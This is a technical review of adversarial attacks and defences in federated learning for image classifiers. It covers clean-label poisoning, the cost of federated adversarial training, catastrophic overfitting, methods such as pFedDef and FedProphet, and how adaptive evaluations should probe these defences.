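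In some systems, poisoned training examples can cause errors of the attacker's choosing even when their labels are correct. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026), from October, describes an attack that replaces selected features of training examples with values typical of malicious data and keeps the labels. The global model then more often classifies malicious examples as harmless if they have been altered in the same way. The attack succeeded more often as more vehicles took part, while accuracy on clean data stayed nearly constant. A server that checked only accuracy on clean reserve data, as in the June 2023 defence, could miss such an attack.

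## Training clients on adversarial examples as a defence

The radio attackers damaged the shared model by training on heavily perturbed signals with correct labels. The same kind of training, with much smaller perturbations, is the standard defence against evasion. During training, each client generates adversarial examples against its own model and trains the model to classify them correctly.

Kim and colleagues credit Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) with first combining adversarial training and federated learning. The combined method looks for global weights w that minimise

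Σₖ (nₖ/n) · E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼Dₖ [ max L(w, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ],

where Dₖ is client k's data. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst allowed perturbation, and training adjusts w to make that loss small. No client can find the exact maximum for a deep network, so each one approximates it with PGD. For each batch of its own examples, a client runs PGD against its current local model, then updates that model's weights on the perturbed examples, with their correct labels. The server still averages the local models as in FedAvg.

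Suppose a linear model predicts a label y, either +1 or −1, from eleven inputs. One input averages y, and the other ten average 0.05y each. An attack with ε = 0.1 reduces the strong input's average to 0.9y but shifts each weak input's average to −0.05y, which points to the wrong class. With ordinary training, the model uses all eleven inputs. With adversarial training, it learns to ignore the weak ones and loses whatever they contributed to its accuracy on clean data.

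### What the client pays

A training step requires one gradient with respect to the weights, and each PGD step requires one with respect to the input, which takes about as much compute. If a client perturbs a share g of its examples with k steps each, it computes about 1 + gk gradients per example instead of one.

| Training data | Gradients per example |
|---|---|
| Clean examples only | 1 |
| FGSM on every example | 2 |
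| Five-step PGD on 30% of examples | 2.5 |
| Ten-step PGD on 50% of examples | 6 |
| Ten-step PGD on every example | 11 |

A client that trains on adversarial examples has to generate them again on every pass through its data. If it has 500 images and makes three passes in each of 400 rounds, running ten-step PGD on every image takes six million extra gradient computations, while an attacker needs ten for each image it wants to alter.

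Kim and colleagues reduce computation by generating new adversarial examples only once every Q rounds. With ten-step PGD on half the data, one pass per round and Q = 10, the average number of gradient computations per example falls from 6 to 1.5. As they increased Q, robust accuracy rose at first, then fell as the examples became outdated.

Using fewer PGD steps in training also saves computation. In *Lorica*, Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 across 15 clients and varied the number of steps.

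| PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.54% | 50.66% |
| 5 | 61.83% | 54.59% |
| 10 | 60.83% | 57.52% |
| 15 | 57.37% | 59.12% |

Increasing the number of steps from three to five improved both clean and robust accuracy. Increasing it from five to 15 more than doubled the computation, raised robust accuracy by about 4.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount. Kim and colleagues found little benefit from perturbing more than 30% of the data.

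### Can one step be enough?

FGSM is attractive for weak devices because it needs less than a fifth as many gradient computations as ten-step PGD. *SAFE* (2026), a system for brain-computer interfaces, uses it for federated adversarial training because clients have limited computing power.

The danger of one-step training is catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes how robust accuracy against PGD can drop to 0% within a few epochs, while robustness to FGSM rises quickly. A developer who tests only with FGSM would think the defence was improving.

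This can happen because FGSM always moves the full distance ε in one step. Suppose the loss along its path is 0.1 at the original image, 3 halfway and 0.2 at the end. FGSM lands on the harmless end point, so training never corrects the error in the middle. PGD takes smaller steps and can find it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the problem to a backdoor because the model overfits to the training perturbation as if it were a trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the model almost completely forgets features that several classes share.

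*SORA* cites evidence that starting FGSM from a random point can prevent the collapse in one-step training, and lists other remedies that adapt the step size or penalise abnormal adversarial examples. But these studies concern centralised training. In a federation, averaging might dilute a collapse on one client, but if every client uses the same one-step method, the global model might have the same weakness. A server with some labelled data could check for this by running PGD against the global model after each round.

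(Readers should check what "FAT" stands for. It means federated adversarial training in the papers on federated learning, but fast adversarial training, usually with one step, in much of the work on catastrophic overfitting.)

### Insiders receive the hardened model

Kim and colleagues added adversarial training to each of the three methods in their 40-client experiment. Clients perturbed half their data with ten-step PGD, using the same budget and step size as the attackers. The FedEM version is called pFedDef. Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy against insiders, and robust accuracy against outsiders, in that order.

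| Dataset | Federated adversarial training | pFedDef | Local adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80, 0.30, 0.77 | 0.66, 0.48, 0.62 | 0.30, 0.28, 0.28 |
| CelebA | 0.78, 0.18, 0.69 | 0.78, 0.35, 0.61 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.37 |
| Fake News | 0.61, 0.00, 0.61 | 0.79, 0.52, 0.53 | 0.79, 0.48, 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.37, 0.07, 0.31 | 0.35, 0.16, 0.29 | 0.26, 0.07, 0.09 |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary federated adversarial training almost eliminated the damage from outsiders, but insiders still reduced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.30. An insider receives the same hardened weights as its victims, so it can compute perturbations that exploit the weaknesses left after training. An outsider computes its perturbations on a separate model, and the hardened model no longer has many of that model's weaknesses.

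The outsider in this test may also be weaker than a real attacker. Kim and colleagues describe its substitute as a separate FedAvg model with a different random seed, and don't mention hardening it. Given what *Defense That Attacks* found about transfer between hardened models, an outsider who hardened its substitute might lower accuracy to well below 0.77.

pFedDef gives each client its own mixture of hardened components, so an insider no longer has an exact copy of the victim's model. Robust accuracy against insiders rises from 0.30 to 0.48. This is the source of the "60%" improvement in the abstract, since 0.48 is 1.6 times 0.30. In absolute terms, the gain is 18 percentage points, and more than half of the perturbed images still fool the model.

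pFedDef resists insiders' attacks better than federated adversarial training, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 14 points lower. If errors on clean and perturbed inputs matter equally, pFedDef is the better choice there only when insiders' attacks make up more than about 44% of inputs. On CelebA the two methods have equal clean accuracy, so pFedDef is the better choice whenever insiders attack. Against outsiders, federated adversarial training did better on every dataset in the table.

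Even without personalisation, hardening lowered FedAvg's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.93 to 0.80. By the same calculation, it is worthwhile once outsiders' attacks exceed about 15% of inputs, or insiders' attacks exceed about 30%. If a missed attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake, hardening is worthwhile at much lower rates. *Federated Hybrid Training and Self-Adversarial Distillation* (2024) reports a similar loss on non-IID data. Compared with FedAvg, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 14.78 points and raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 19.04 points.

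Kim and colleagues attribute part of pFedDef's success to clients' models differing more from each other. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between clients' boundaries in adversarial directions grew from 4.48 under FedEM to 32.7 under pFedDef. But adversarial training also moves each boundary further from the image. If two boundaries move from distances of 10 and 12 to 60 and 72, the difference between them grows from 2 to 12, even though the second is still 20% further away. Gradient misalignment rose only from 0.78 to 0.85, an increase much smaller than its standard deviation of about 0.5 across clients. The evidence that adversarial training makes each model harder to fool is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes the models less alike.

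Tuning the hardened FedAvg model locally made it about as robust as pFedDef without having to train three components, but attackers could still use the last global model.

### When some clients cannot afford it

In pFedDef, clients with spare computing power perturb more of their data to compensate for those that can't. The aim is to give each of FedEM's presumed data sources its fair share of adversarial examples. If G is the desired share for the whole federation, the clients choose their own shares F_c to minimise

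Σₘ |Σ_c F_c n_c πᶜₘ − G Σ_c n_c πᶜₘ|,

where no client may exceed its limit R_c. As before, n_c is the number of examples at client c and πᶜₘ is the weight of source m in its mixture.

Suppose three clients have 1,000 images each and G is 30%. Clients A and B draw 80% of their data from source 1 and 20% from source 2, while C has the opposite mix. The federation needs 540 adversarial examples from source 1 and 360 from source 2. If A can't generate any, the best solution is for B to perturb 60% of its images and C 30%. B does A's share because their data is alike, and A benefits through the components they both train. With ten-step PGD, B computes an average of about seven gradients per training image, and A computes one.

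The procedure picks clients at random and raises each one's share until the total shortfall stops shrinking, so it may miss the best solution. In the CIFAR-10 test, some clients could perturb up to 70% of their data and the rest could perturb none. Compensation improved robustness most when few clients had spare resources, and clean accuracy stayed about the same.

The calculation needs every client's mixture weights. If the server collects them, it has to keep them secret from insiders.

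Letting weak clients skip adversarial training can also leave the global model with almost no robustness. In *FedProphet*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested FedRBN, in which weak clients train only on clean data and receive normalisation statistics from clients able to do adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with a mix of common devices, FedRBN reached 84.81% accuracy on clean images and 42.88% under PGD. On Caltech-256, which has larger images, clean accuracy was 78.38%, but accuracy fell to 3.14% under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack.

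*When Data is Scarce, Learn to Adapt* (2026) reports a much better result with FAML, a method based on meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly. Adversarial training on a single client gave about the same robust accuracy as on all of them, with higher clean accuracy. The best competing method took 3.5 times as much computing time per round. The benchmarks all use small images, so they don't show whether FAML would avoid FedRBN's failure on larger ones. Depending on one client for robustness also makes that client an obvious target for poisoning. *Slack federated adversarial training* (2025) likewise combines clients that train normally with clients that train adversarially, using a separate averaging stage to merge the two groups.

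### Saving memory and communication

Clients need enough memory as well as computing power for adversarial training. A device that can't hold the whole model in memory has to keep moving parts of it to and from storage, and PGD multiplies these transfers because every step passes through the network again. Smaller models avoid the problem but are less accurate. In Tang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, a small network had 66.57% clean and 54.33% robust accuracy after federated adversarial training, compared with 79.74% and 56.76% for a network that needed five times the memory.

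FedProphet divides the large network into seven modules and trains them in order. A client perturbs the features that enter the current module and trains the module to classify them through a temporary linear layer. Training by module cuts the memory needed for the CIFAR-10 network from 302 MB to about 60 MB. Devices with more memory and speed train several modules together.

The table compares FedProphet with training the whole network at once. All clients used ten-step PGD in training. The attack on the global model used 20 PGD steps with a budget of 8/255 and was computed from the model's weights, which an insider could access. Each accuracy cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD.

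| Dataset and devices | Whole network | FedProphet | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mixed devices | 79.74%, 56.76% | 77.79%, 59.22% | 2.4× |
| CIFAR-10, mostly weak devices | 79.74%, 56.76% | 76.47%, 59.51% | 1.9× |
| Caltech-256, mixed devices | 46.56%, 19.76% | 45.04%, 19.74% | 10.8× |
| Caltech-256, mostly weak devices | 46.56%, 19.76% | 43.39%, 14.93% | 7.7× |

FedProphet lost 1.5 to 3.3 points of clean accuracy. It kept or improved robust accuracy in three of the four cases. In the fourth, Caltech-256 with mostly weak devices, robust accuracy fell by almost 5 points, about a quarter of its original value. FedProphet needed the stronger devices to train more than one module at a time. When every client trained only one, clean accuracy on Caltech-256 fell to 14.67%.

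Training modules separately is risky because a small change in one module's input could become a large change in the next one's. Tang and colleagues add a penalty of strength μ on the size of the features and prove that a module's output moves by at most

‖Δz‖₂ ≤ g/μ + √(2c/μ + g²/μ²),

where c limits how much the perturbation can raise the module's loss and g is the length of the loss gradient at the features. The limit is loose at the setting they use, μ = 10⁻⁵. With c = 0.1 and g = 0, it still allows a movement of 141. In practice, the server doesn't rely on it. Clients measure how far the features actually move, and the server uses these measurements to set the perturbation budget for the next module.

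*Sylva*, a 2025 method that Qi and colleagues extended in *Lorica*, mainly reduces communication. Clients start from a pretrained vision transformer, freeze most of its weights and train small additional matrices. They share these matrices but keep their final classifiers private. The comparison below is for the mid-sized transformer on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer used in vehicles.

| Method | Memory | Time per epoch | Upload time |
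|---|---|---|---|
| Standard federated adversarial training | 4.86 GB | 1,130 s | 13.8 s |
| *Sylva* | 3.14 GB | 910 s | 0.8 s |
| *Lorica* | 2.73 GB | 800 s | 0.7 s |

Uploads became about 20 times faster, but training time fell by only 19% with *Sylva* and 29% with *Lorica*, because clients still had to run PGD through the whole transformer.

The accuracy results are harder to trust. On CIFAR-10, *Sylva* had 59.03% accuracy on clean images and 55.03% under PGD, while *Lorica* had 60.83% on clean images and 57.52% under PGD. Both did worse under FGSM than under PGD, although PGD should be the stronger attack. Some competing methods scored higher under attack than on clean images. For example, FedAvg with PGD training had 39.25% clean accuracy and 42.50% under PGD. An effective attack should not raise accuracy, so the attacks were probably too weak or the clean and PGD accuracies were measured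 under different conditions.

*Towards Communication-Efficient Adversarial Federated Learning for Robust Edge Intelligence* (2025) also starts from a pretrained model, but uses it as a teacher for the clients' models. It penalises a local model whose predictions on perturbed inputs differ from the global model's predictions on clean ones.

This penalty addresses the drift between local models trained on non-IID data, which affects many of these systems. *CalFAT* (2022) linked uneven labels to unstable adversarial training and lower clean accuracy. In *FedCART*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found severe losses when some classes are rare across the whole federation, so their server retrains an additional classifier on balanced artificial features.

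### Reweighting an image's singular values

Xiong and colleagues add a filter to adversarial training. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes an image x as a sum of simple patterns:

x = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U and V define the patterns, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ give their strengths. The filter multiplies these strengths by a mask M that the client learns during training, then rebuilds the image as U(Σ ⊙ M)Vᵀ, where ⊙ multiplies matching entries.

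A 2 × 2 image with 6 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere has singular values of 10, for a uniform grey, and 2, for the contrast between the diagonal and the other pixels. Multiplying these values by a mask of 1 and 0.5 keeps the grey and halves the contrast, giving 5.5 on the diagonal and 4.5 elsewhere. The filter should learn to weaken patterns that perturbations exploit and keep those that identify the object.

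Each client trains on clean and perturbed images with equal weight, so running k-step PGD on every image requires about k + 2 gradient computations per image, plus the decompositions. Xiong and colleagues report no timings. The table lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under the 100-step Basic Iterative Method (BIM).

| Dataset, network and data | Federated adversarial training | With the filter |
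|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11, IID | 93.53%, 84.22% | 92.62%, 85.39% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11, non-IID | 86.14%, 49.00% | 83.56%, 53.59% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, non-IID | 74.50%, 47.38% | 77.49%, 56.45% |
| SVHN, VGG11, IID | 95.69%, 54.13% | 95.67%, 61.55% |
| SVHN, VGG11, non-IID | 93.56%, 32.90% | 94.05%, 36.30% |
| SVHN, WideResNet, non-IID | 90.75%, 25.70% | 92.00%, 28.82% |

For VGG11 on non-IID data, the filter raised robust accuracy by 4.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.40 on SVHN. It lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and slightly raised it on SVHN. The gap between IID and non-IID data was much larger, at 35 points on CIFAR-10 for ordinary federated adversarial training. Xiong and colleagues don't test their adversarial training loss without the filter, so part of the gain could come from how they combine clean and perturbed images.

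### Attacks adapted to the defence

A defence can appear strong because the attack used to test it doesn't account for it. An adaptive evaluation assumes that attackers know how the defence works and change their method accordingly. For ordinary adversarial training, running PGD on the hardened weights is a reasonable start, since the gradients already reflect the training. AutoAttack provides a further check. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the whole network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.76% under PGD and 55.01% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack found few weaknesses that PGD had missed.

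pFedDef remained robust when Kim and colleagues repeated their test of colluding insiders, who average their perturbations. But averaging can make a perturbation smaller. Three perpendicular perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.5 have an average with a norm of only 2.6, and Kim and colleagues don't mention scaling it back up. A better test would compute one full-sized perturbation on an equal mixture of the three components. They did try attacks with more PGD steps, which lowered pFedDef's accuracy less than that of ordinary federated adversarial training.

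Xiong and colleagues report no attack adapted to their filter. They used BIM and three variants, all computed on the attacker's "local surrogate model". They don't say whether that model had the filter or had undergone adversarial training. The high accuracy under attack suggests that it differed substantially from the victims' models. In the IID runs, all clients start from the same weights and make one local pass, so an attacker with a hardened copy would have nearly white-box access. Yet VGG11 kept 84.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even without the filter, while the network of Mądry and colleagues kept only 45.8% under twenty-step PGD with the same perturbation budget.

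An insider who knew about the filter would include it when computing gradients. This can make the gradients unstable, because the derivatives of the patterns contain terms like 1/(σᵢ² − σⱼ²), which become very large when two singular values are close. An attack that fails for this reason doesn't show that the model is robust. The insider could instead apply the filter when computing the loss but treat it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. The insider could also restrict the perturbation to patterns that their own mask preserves.

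The victims' masks might differ from the attacker's, because in the printed algorithm the server averages the weights but not the masks. To allow for this, an attacker could average gradients over several plausible masks at each step. With ten masks, a 100-step attack would need 1,000 gradients per image, still far fewer than the defender computes during training.
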